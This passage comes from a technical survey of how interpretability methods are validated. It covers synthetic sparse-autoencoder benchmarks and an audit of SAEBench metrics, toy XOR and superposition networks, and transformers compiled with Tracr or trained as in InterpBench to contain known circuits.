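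5. Multiply each direction by its strength, then add up the results and a constant offset.

Suppose "animal", "dog" and "bird" all pass their thresholds. Dog and bird are siblings, so only one is kept, say dog. If animal has a strength of 6 and its average is 5, a dog strength of 4.5 is scaled to 4.5 × 6/5 = 5.4. The activation is 6 times the animal direction plus 5.4 times the dog direction, plus the contributions of any other active features. On average, about 34 features are active at once.

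An SAE trained on this data receives only the final sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 directions, a quarter of the true number, because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has room for.

### Two measures of recovery

Since the true features are known, the benchmark can score an SAE directly. *GT-MCC* (ground-truth mean correlation coefficient) measures whether the SAE has the right directions. It pairs each SAE direction with a different true direction, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over them:

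GT-MCC = average of |cos(SAE direction, true direction)| over the matched pairs

*GT-F1* measures whether SAE features are active on the right inputs. It matches each SAE feature to a true feature and treats it as a detector for that feature. Suppose the true feature is active on 100 inputs, and the SAE feature is active on 120, including 90 of those 100. The SAE feature's precision is 90/120 = 0.75 and its recall is 90/100 = 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.82. GT-F1 is the average F1 over all SAE features.

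The measures don't always agree. An SAE feature that is active too often loses precision, which lowers GT-F1, but its direction can still match the known feature's.

No SAE that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained was perfect by either measure. The best GT-F1 was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations with the true labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs missed.

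The benchmark also gives a new reason to distrust explained variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their active features one at a time, taking the direction that best fits what is still unexplained. They reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more variance, but their GT-MCC and GT-F1 both fell.

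### Auditing SAEBench

SAEBench is the standard suite of metrics for comparing SAEs. David Chanin used the synthetic model to test three SAEBench metrics in his May 2026 audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He had helped create both SAEBench and the synthetic model.

*Sparse probing* again scores the accuracy of a classifier that uses only a few SAE features, here the k most informative.

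*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Suppose it learns to recognise doctors from data in which every doctor is a man and everyone else is a woman. It may rely on gender and so get only 60% right on balanced data. A classifier trained without the bias gets 90%. The experimenter ablates the N SAE features most associated with gender. If the biased classifier's accuracy rises to 75%, half the gap has closed and the score is 0.5.

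*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then ablates the N SAE features that matter most to one classifier and compares that classifier's drop in accuracy with the drop in the others. If that classifier loses 20 points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15.

Chanin made synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR. A probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether either of two features is. TPP uses groups of four sibling features, and SCR uses pairs of features from different trees.

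There were 35 trained SAEs, from five architectures at seven sparsity levels each. Chanin added three degraded controls, two with random weights and one with shuffled decoder directions. There was also an oracle, whose directions were the 4,096 most common true features and whose encoder returned their exact strengths. Its GT-MCC and GT-F1 are both 1 by construction.

Some tasks served as negative controls. They concerned the 12,288 rarer features, which an SAE of this size is assumed not to hold, so a metric's scores on them shouldn't rise with the SAE's quality. These are the rank correlations with GT-MCC across the 35 trained SAEs:

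| Metric and task | k = 1 or N = 10 | k = 4 or N = 100 | k = 16 or N = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing, one rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| TPP, common features | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

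Sparse probing does well, with clear correlations on common features and weak ones on the single-feature control. But its scores saturate. With k = 16, almost every trained SAE detected single common features with over 99% accuracy, even though their GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

TPP has no correlation with GT-MCC at its usual setting of N = 10. It also tracks quality better on features the SAE isn't supposed to represent than on features it is supposed to represent. SCR looks good at N = 10, but at N = 500 better SAEs get lower scores.

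Some of the positive correlations may come from sparsity. In these 35 SAEs, GT-MCC tends to rise or level off as more SAE features are active at once, while GT-F1 mostly falls. A metric that only rewarded having more active features would therefore correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1. TPP at N = 500 (0.60 and −0.49) and single-feature probing at k = 16 (0.49 and −0.22) both fit that pattern.

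Chanin counts a metric as successful if it tracks either measure, so such a metric would pass. Probing for combinations of features is more convincing because, at k = 16, it correlates with both measures (0.87 and 0.51).

### Why the oracle matters

At N = 10, where SCR correlates best with GT-MCC, it still gave the perfect oracle a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Degraded controls could not have revealed this. Chanin also made two such controls from a real SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one with a shuffled decoder and one with random weights:

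| SAE | Sparse probing | Automated interpretability | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.208 | 0.046 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | −0.002 | 0.004 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.291 |

RAVEL is a test of causal editing, like the one that moves Paris to Japan. On this evidence, SCR looks like one of the best metrics, because its score falls to zero for both damaged SAEs. Sparse probing looks worse because it doesn't register the shuffled decoder at all. (The result for TPP is less clear, since its score for the intact SAE varied by about 0.03 between reruns.)

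Degraded controls, such as noise ladders, test only whether a metric can distinguish a bad explanation from a decent one. A metric's score could rise from 0 for a useless SAE to 0.4 for a mediocre one, then fall to 0.3 for a perfect one. The metric would pass every test that uses degraded controls, yet a developer maximising it would get a mediocre SAE. Only a test that includes a perfect SAE can reveal this flaw.

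It is uncertain why SCR gives the oracle a lower score, but one possible cause is that it ablates a fixed number of features. In the oracle, a single feature represents the spurious concept exactly, so nine of the ten ablated features represent something else, such as related concepts. Removing them could damage information that the classifier needs. In a worse SAE, the concept may be spread over several features, so ablating ten does less damage to other information. This would also help explain why the correlation turns negative at N = 500.

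Including damaged SAEs can also make a metric look better than it is. TPP's correlation with GT-MCC at N = 10 is −0.03 among the trained SAEs but 0.18 once the controls and the oracle are included. The first figure is the relevant one because developers want to choose between trained SAEs.

### Reruns and training

In one of two further tests on real SAEs, Chanin computed each metric five times on the same Gemma SAE, using different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets, 4.4% for SCR at N = 10, and 39% for TPP at N = 10. Chanin calculates that if two SAEs are tested once each, their scores must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations for the difference to be reliable. For SCR at N = 500, this is a difference of 0.086, compared with an average score of 0.351.

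The other test measured four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The SCR and TPP scores of all four fell during training at N = 500, and the SCR scores of two fell at N = 10.

Chanin reads the declines at N = 500 as implying that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. But the fitted slopes leave out the first 100 million tokens, so they show only that SAEs scored worse after long training than after short training. The test also assumes that longer training makes an SAE better. This is plausible, but the assumption isn't needed with the synthetic data, where recovery can be measured directly.

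The metrics were also poor at distinguishing similar SAEs, which is the comparison developers usually need to make. Chanin trained four variants of one architecture, with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores distinguished the variants reliably, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 across very different SAEs but only 0.08 across the four variants.

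### How much depends on the synthetic model

A correlation on synthetic data is useful only if it also holds in real models. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the synthetic model. SCR's correlation with GT-MCC at N = 10 was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, 0.30 when features were active half as often, and −0.10 when they were active 1.5 times as often. Chanin concludes that these differences are far too large to come from the random choice of tasks.

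This is weaker evidence than it looks, because each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. If a metric ranks five SAEs perfectly, moving the best one to the bottom of its ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0. The main result, from 35 SAEs and three sets of tasks, is much better supported, and so is the oracle's low score.

The results of the negative controls also depend on the model. Across all the SAEs, including the controls and the oracle, sparse probing's correlation on single rare features was 0.23 in the standard version but 0.67 and 0.73 in two of the variants. According to Chanin, when rare features are active more often, a classifier can detect them through common features that tend to accompany them. An SAE can therefore carry information about a feature it has no direction for, so a high correlation on a control task, including TPP's, is weaker evidence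 against the metric.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their synthetic model is realistic enough because it reproduces patterns known from real SAEs. For example, Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly in both settings, yet they recover features best in the synthetic model and do well on SAEBench. But using SAEBench results to support the synthetic model, and then using the synthetic model to judge SAEBench, is somewhat circular. Other patterns don't have this problem, such as the finding that SAEs detect concepts less well than ordinary classifiers.

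The model also assumes that every feature is a linear direction, and nobody knows how many features it should have or how much they should overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present it as a minimum standard. If an SAE fails when its own assumptions hold exactly, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on a language model. The same reasoning applies to a metric that fails on the synthetic activations.

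### Metrics that need real language

Two of the metrics in SAEBench can't be tested with synthetic activations. RAVEL requires a language model whose answers can change, and automated interpretability requires features with a meaning to describe, which synthetic features lack. Automated interpretability is one of the most widely used SAE metrics, but without ground truth here, researchers can test only its reliability.

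van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, did this in July 2026 with SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They varied four choices that should ideally make little difference: the collection of texts, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They used four versions of the metric:

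- *Simulation* asks a language model to predict how strongly the feature will respond.
- *Detection* is like the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, based on whole passages.
- *Fuzzing* is like the version that Heap and colleagues used, based on marked words.
- *Purity* measures whether strong activations occur only where the described concept appears.

Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

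ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

If features differ from one another with a variance of 0.03, and repeated scores of the same feature vary by 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which they call good. Below 0.5 is poor. The results for Pythia-160M were:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
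| Draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

When the examples were redrawn, a feature's simulation score was no closer to its own earlier score than to another feature's. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and the SAE's architecture for less than 7%. The descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed, so comparing descriptions doesn't reveal that the scores are unstable.

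van der Ben and colleagues conclude that a comparison of architectures based on one draw and one collection of texts can't be trusted. For the draw, this seems too pessimistic. The percentages describe scores of single features, whereas a comparison of architectures uses averages over many features, and random variation shrinks when averaged. Over 1,000 features it shrinks by a factor of about 32. When Chanin reran automated interpretability on the Gemma SAE, each time with 1,000 randomly chosen features, the average score had a standard deviation of only 0.004. An SAE's average can therefore be repeatable even though its list of best features is not.

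The choice of text collection is a bigger problem for comparisons, because it can shift all the scores together. On Pythia, the average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But reliability was also poor between two collections of general web text, where specialised features are a less likely explanation.

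van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers repeat their evaluation over several draws and report the ICC. They stress that this checks reliability, not validity.

### Checking the yardstick

The audit judges other metrics by GT-MCC, which is itself a metric that needs validating. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested matching scores of this type on hand-constructed representations. Its version matches learned variables to true ones by how strongly their values correlate across samples. The score was 0.83 when the learned variables were pure noise and there were half as many of them as samples.

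The score is so high because matching picks the best of many candidates. Joshi and colleagues show that with m candidates and n samples, the best match to a given variable has a correlation of about √(2 ln m / n) by chance. For the case above, the formula gives only 0.48. They attribute the rest of the score to the small sample, though that is a large gap for sample size to explain.

The same thing happens with directions, where the number of dimensions takes the place of the number of samples. Take one true feature and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the sizes in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment. The cosine between two random directions is typically around 0.1, and the chance that a given pair exceeds 0.36, ignoring the sign, is only about 1 in 4,500. But with 3,200 candidates, there is a roughly even chance that at least one does. A best match of about 0.36 is therefore no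 evidence that an SAE has found anything. (The formula gives 0.40, slightly too high.)

Joshi and colleagues recommend reporting the score of a random representation of the same size. This is better advice than their rule against trusting these scores when m is more than a tenth of n. That rule would make GT-MCC useless, because each SAE direction has 16,384 candidates in 768 dimensions. Yet their own formula gives a chance level of only 0.16, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The trained SAEs scored between 0.56 and 0.79, far above chance, so luck doesn't explain the audit's results.

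They also found that matching scores don't penalize missing variables. A representation that kept only one of ten true variables still scored a perfect 1.0, because the score averages over matched pairs. GT-MCC also averages this way, so an SAE with ten perfect directions would score higher than one with 4,000 very good ones. This doesn't affect the audit, in which every SAE had 4,096 directions, but it rules out using GT-MCC alone to compare SAEs of different sizes.

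Because GT-MCC is an average, SAEs with very different kinds of error can also get similar scores. If every SAE direction were an equal mix of two unrelated features, GT-MCC would be about 0.71. An SAE that found two thirds of its features exactly and had random directions for the rest would get almost the same score. A researcher who wanted to interpret individual features would much prefer the second SAE.

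Finally, GT-MCC can't detect a shuffled decoder, because it depends only on the set of decoder directions, and shuffling changes only which encoder unit each direction goes with. Sparse probing can't detect the shuffle either, because it uses only the encoder. The correlation between sparse probing and GT-MCC must therefore arise because training improves the encoder and the decoder together. That is good enough for ranking SAEs trained in the usual way, but a high probing score is not direct evidence that an SAE's directions are right. GT-F1 would detect the shuffled decoder, provided it matches SAE features to true ones by direction, as in SynthSAEBench.

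## Small networks trained on known functions

Synthetic activations have known features, but no network computes anything with them, so they can't be used to test metrics that score explanations of a computation. For those metrics, researchers often train a tiny network on a function they choose, so they know the right output for every input. The network can also be small enough for a computer to try every possible explanation.

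Researchers who train a network on a known function may not know how the network computes it. Training rewards the network only for its outputs, so gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, can settle on any mechanism that produces the right ones.

### One function, two algorithms

XOR is a function of two inputs, each 0 or 1. Its output is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Here are two ways to compute it:

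1. (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
2. (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An interchange intervention can distinguish the two formulas, but a metric based only on outputs can't. Suppose a network has one neuron for each of a formula's two intermediate steps. The intervention runs the network on (1, 1) but sets the second neuron to the value it has on (1, 0). If the network uses the first formula, "a AND b" changes from 1 to 0 and the output becomes 1. If it uses the second, "b AND NOT a" is 0 for both inputs, so the output stays 0.

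Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. It describes earlier work in which such networks learned either a "clock" or a "pizza" algorithm, depending on how the architecture used attention. A researcher who treated "clock" as the ground truth for all of them would mark correct explanations of the "pizza" networks as wrong.

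### Counting the explanations of an XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how many explanations meet the usual standards. They trained networks with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. Each network has 18 connections, so it contains 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) possible circuits, each made by keeping some connections and deleting the rest. They ran every circuit on its own and selected those that computed XOR perfectly.

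They then labelled the neurons in each surviving circuit with logic gates, working from the inputs to the output. A label counts as consistent if some threshold divides the neuron's activations into 0s and 1s that match the gate's outputs.

A separate search started from the algorithm. By their count, there are 56 ways to write XOR using AND, OR and NOT with at most three levels of nesting. For a given formula, they tried assigning its intermediate steps to different groups of neurons and kept the assignments with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. They report these results for two networks:

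| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that compute XOR on their own | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent ways to label those circuits | 45,543 | 114,230 |
| Formulas with perfect IIA | 2 of 2 tried | 4 of 56 tried |
| Ways to place those formulas in the network | 159 | 12 |

Neither standard leaves a single explanation. This is the problem of *non-identifiability*: the evidence a criterion uses doesn't determine which explanation is right.

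The totals overstate how much the explanations disagree, though. One neuron in the second network is most active on (0, 0), least active on (1, 1), and in between on the other two inputs. With a threshold of 0.321, only (0, 0) counts as 1, so the neuron computes "neither". Lowering the threshold to −0.003 makes every input except (1, 1) count as 1, so the neuron computes "not both". Both labels partially describe a neuron whose activity falls as more inputs are switched on, but Méloux and colleagues count them as rivals.

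The four formulas that passed the intervention test in the second network are all rewordings of (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), some with a redundant step added. None is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), so interventions did narrow down the algorithm in that network. They mostly left open its wording and its location, since either of two neurons could represent "a OR b".

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of formula placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates.

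Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Joining any of these to the intact earlier layers makes a circuit for the whole network. So the problem extends beyond logic gates, although this experiment counted circuits and didn't test them with interventions.

### Breaking the tie

A 2026 series on the forum LessWrong put rival circuits from one XOR network through a succession of tests. Several circuits gave the right output on all four inputs, and noisy or unusual inputs didn't settle which of the best two was the better explanation. The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, patches activations between a normal run and a run on a different input, and asks four questions:

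- *Sufficiency*: do the circuit's normal activations restore the output in the other run?
- *Necessity*: does replacing the circuit's activations in the normal run destroy the output?
- *Completeness*: is the rest of the network unable to restore the output without the circuit?
- *Independence*: does the output survive when the rest of the network is disturbed?

Several circuits had perfect scores on sufficiency and necessity. One set of neurons scored highest on both completeness and independence, but several ways of connecting those neurons tied.

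The winning candidate isn't necessarily the right circuit, because nobody knew beforehand which circuit was right. The experiment usefully shows that completeness and independence separate candidates that sufficiency and necessity don't, but testing on a network trained only on XOR can't establish whether they separate them correctly.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Researchers can also mistakenly think they know a toy model's mechanism. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues built a toy model to test *parameter decomposition*, which splits a network's weights into parts that each carry out one mechanism. The network has 100 inputs, most of them zero at any given time. For each input x it must output x + ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A skip connection carries x past the neurons, so the neurons only have to supply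 the ReLUs, but there are 100 ReLUs and only 50 neurons.

The obvious solution gives 50 of the inputs a neuron each and ignores the rest. If an active input is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, leaving out its ReLU produces an average squared error of 1/6. This happens for half the inputs, so the average across all of them is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06 and treated all 100 inputs similarly. It therefore seemed to perform *computation in superposition*, which means computing more such functions than it has neurons.

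This reading affected how researchers tested their methods. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a later decomposition method and tested it on the same network. The expected result was one component of the input weights for each of the 100 functions.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues challenged the reading in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026). They traced the network's advantage to the skip connection. The network first writes each input along a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional space, and these directions aren't quite at right angles. Suppose two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.1. If the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the skip connection delivers 1 and 0.1. The neurons now have to cancel the stray 0.1 as well as supply the ReLUs. Their actual task is

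y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the corrections.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained the network with M set to zero. On sparse inputs, it did not beat the obvious solution, though a network computing in superposition still should have. As they increased M gradually from zero, the loss fell almost in proportion.

To test whether the corrections merely helped training find a good solution that would then work without them, Bhagat and colleagues took a network trained with the corrections and continued training it without them. Its loss immediately rose to at least that of the obvious solution. They also derived weights from M, without training, that beat the obvious solution on the original task. They hadn't fully worked out what the trained network does, which is why the title includes "probably".

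The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that researchers who compare a network's loss with a baseline must also check the network's mechanism. Beating the loss of the obvious solution without superposition had shown that the network wasn't using that solution, but it could still have been using another one without superposition.

### A repaired toy model

Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of both the original paper and the critique, later helped produce a version that does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection, so there was nothing left to correct. The network still learned half the functions and ignored the rest, so they also had to change the training loss from the square of the error to its fourth power.

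Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes large errors more than squaring them does. Suppose a network can either get one function right and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.8 on both. With squares, the total loss is 1 for the first option and 1.28 for the second. With fourth powers, the first is still 1 but the second is only 0.82, so sharing the neurons gives a lower loss. The trained network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and the obvious solution was about 28 times worse on the new loss.

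This time, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tested the mechanism directly. Each input strongly activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. They moved the activation values produced by one input onto the neurons in another input's set. For every pair of inputs with sets of equal size, the largest output was the one for the second input. The set of strongly active neurons therefore identifies the input, as their explanation predicts.

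They then rebuilt the network from a description made up of the list of sets and three numbers that determine all the weights. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's. The description leaves some of the weights unexplained, but this result is far stronger evidence than a low loss alone.

Networks built with hand-designed sets did just as well, at 1.12 times the original loss. The trained network's own sets therefore couldn't have been deduced from the task, though they can be read unambiguously from its weights. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use the network as ground truth for testing decomposition methods, which is possible only because they first worked out what training had produced.

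### Accepting several explanations

In response to non-identifiability, Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

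The comparison with physics fits rewordings of a formula well but rival circuits less well, because rival circuits can imply different effects of removing a particular neuron. Running a circuit on its own tests only whether it is sufficient, and 85 circuits can all be sufficient at once. Having many passing circuits is therefore a problem mainly for researchers who want to call one of them *the* circuit.

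### Axioms for an explanation

Another response is to demand more of an explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to successive parts of the network. The researcher must also supply two translations, one from activations to the program's symbols and one back again. The explanation then has to pass four tests, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

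| | Run the program from the start | Run one step on the network's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the internal states | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence |
| Put the result back into the network and compare outputs | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |

Each test gives an error rate ε, the share of inputs on which the comparison fails. Testing single steps isn't enough because errors can accumulate. If a program has ten steps and each fails on 1% of inputs, the whole program could fail on as many as 10%.

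Palumbo and colleagues applied the tests to a small transformer trained to solve logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false", and the question is whether all ten can hold at once. The transformer was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer reads the conditions, and 34 neurons in the second layer test different combinations of values for the variables. The answer is yes if any of these neurons is active.

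The 34 neurons have two descriptions. The simple one lists combinations for each neuron and predicts that the neuron is active if any of them solves the puzzle. The other uses a decision tree for each neuron, which can also capture combinations that make the neuron less active.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for internal states | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Error rate for outputs | 0.29% | 1.28% |

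The simple lists would score best on a metric based on outputs, and the trees would score best on one based on internal states. This is probably because several neurons can be active on the same solvable puzzle, so a mistake about one seldom changes the answer. The internal error rates look high partly because a prediction counts as wrong if it gets even one of the 34 neurons wrong.

The axioms leave the researcher considerable freedom. In the puzzle network, a neuron counts as active when its activation exceeds 0.5, but the translation back into activations sets active neurons to 2. Without that boost, the output error rate rises to 24.9% for the trees and 13.5% for the lists.

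Rounding mattered even more when Palumbo and colleagues tested a published explanation of a network that does modular addition. The explanation passed perfectly when they treated intermediate values as equal if those values had the same effect later in the computation. When they instead rounded the values of one step to one decimal place, the error rate for its internal states was 100%. They acknowledge that the lenient comparison limits what the axioms can establish about the network's internal workings.

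The axioms also don't guarantee a unique explanation, and Palumbo and colleagues regard them as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. But the axioms separate kinds of error that a single score would hide, as with the lists and the trees.

### What a metric can still be tested for

Even when more than one explanation fits a network, many others are definitely wrong, and a metric should give them low scores. For example, the label "a AND NOT b" is wrong for a neuron that is active only on (1, 1), whichever circuit the researcher prefers. Researchers can test a metric's diagnosticity by pairing false labels like this with correct ones, even if there is no unique correct explanation.

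Researchers can also check that a metric gives equivalent explanations the same score. Two of the formulas that passed in the second XOR network use the same two neurons and differ only in whether they describe each neuron by a gate or by its negation. They make the same predictions about every input and every swap, so if a faithfulness metric scores them differently, the difference must come from the wording.

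In a network small enough to search completely, the reference can be a set of circuits instead of a single one. The experimenter then checks whether the metric ranks circuits in the set above those outside it. If the set contains every circuit with the right outputs, a good result shows only that the metric agrees with a comparison of outputs. Defining the set by interventions that the metric doesn't use would be more informative.

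New interventions can also test how well a metric chooses between explanations that have fit equally well so far. The experimenter scores the explanations, then removes a neuron that only some of them include and checks which ones predicted the effect. If the metric works well, explanations with higher scores should predict better. This test can be used on networks whose mechanism is unknown, but it measures predictive success, and two different explanations may keep predicting equally well.

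None of these tests can validate a score for how closely a circuit matches the correct one. Training a network on a known function doesn't give it a single correct circuit, so researchers have to impose one to validate such a score.

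## Transformers built to contain a known circuit

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. The MOS 6502, which ran early home computers and video games, has 3,510 transistors, and a simulation reproduces the state of every one. Jonas and Kording removed transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the rest stopped only some of the games, even though each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as adding two numbers. A researcher could wrongly conclude from these results that some transistors are specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong.

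A neuroscientist who got similar results from a brain would have no way of knowing they were misleading. Jonas and Kording therefore argue for testing methods on artificial systems whose workings are known, though they caution against generalising from chips to brains. Interpretability researchers can build the known system as a transformer, which is closer to the models they study than a chip is to a brain.

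### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr*, by Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text, and every layer reads from these lists and adds to them. Attention layers move information between positions by taking weighted averages, while feed-forward layers transform the numbers at each position separately.

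The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, and Tracr turns it into a feed-forward layer. A "select" operation chooses which positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation averages the values found there. Tracr combines these two operations into an attention head, one of the units of an attention layer.

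One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, selects the current position and all earlier ones, and averages the marks:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Fraction of "x" so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

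Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. Draw a graph of the operations and how they depend on one another.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
3. Translate each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block.
4. Assign these blocks to layers, in an order that respects the graph.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the list of numbers at each position.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

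In the compiled model, a feed-forward layer computes the marks, and an attention head averages them. At position 4, the head gives each of the four positions a weight of 1/4, so the result is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1/2. Attention can't give a position a weight of exactly zero, but Tracr scales up the attention scores so much that the unselected positions get almost no weight.

The model has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. It also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr's models alternate between attention and feed-forward layers and always start with attention. The correct circuit is therefore one feed-forward layer and one attention head. There is no doubt about which components compute the output, unlike in the trained XOR networks.

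### Why compiled transformers are too easy

Compiled weights are very different from trained ones. Most weights and activations are zero, the model uses only a small part of its activations for the task, and no two variables share a dimension, so there is no superposition. A method could therefore find the circuit by looking for nonzero components. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Tracr often produces more layers than a program needs.

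Lindner and colleagues warn that methods might exploit the tidiness of compiled models, so they regard success on these models as a minimum requirement. They also point out that a good method might fail on compiled models because it relies on a property that only trained models have. The RASP language is also restrictive. An attention head in RASP either selects a position or doesn't, and a program gives one definite output, while components of real language models often make some words only slightly more or less likely.

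Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions, while keeping all other weights fixed. The counting model worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model also sorted nearly everything correctly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. The original stores each token's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed model seems to store it as a single number. Even this limited training had changed part of the mechanism, so the program was no longer an exact ground truth for that model.

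### Training a network to keep its circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train a new transformer from scratch but force it to follow a compiled one. They start from interchange intervention training, which rewards the new network for responding to swaps as the compiled model does. Their stricter version also swaps components outside the circuit and penalises any change in the output. For a base input b and a source input s, the three losses are:

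Interchange loss = Loss(H with V from s, N with Π(V) from s)

Strictness loss = Loss(y, N with U from s)

Behaviour loss = Loss(y, N with no swap)

H is the compiled model, N is the new network, and both run on the input b. V is a component of H, and Π(V) is the matching part of N. U is a component of N outside the circuit, and y is the correct output for b.

The strictness loss is necessary because a network can pass the other two tests even when components outside the circuit can affect its output. Suppose the network should output 3x + 2. The circuit's component outputs this, two others output x and −x, and the network adds all three. The two extra outputs cancel out, so the answer is always right, and swapping the circuit's component has the predicted effect. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 4, swapping only the component that outputs x changes the answer from 5 to 8.

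Swapping components outside the circuit one at a time could miss their effects, because they could act as backups for one another. For the newer models, Gupta and colleagues therefore swap each of these components with a probability of 50%, so that many change at once.

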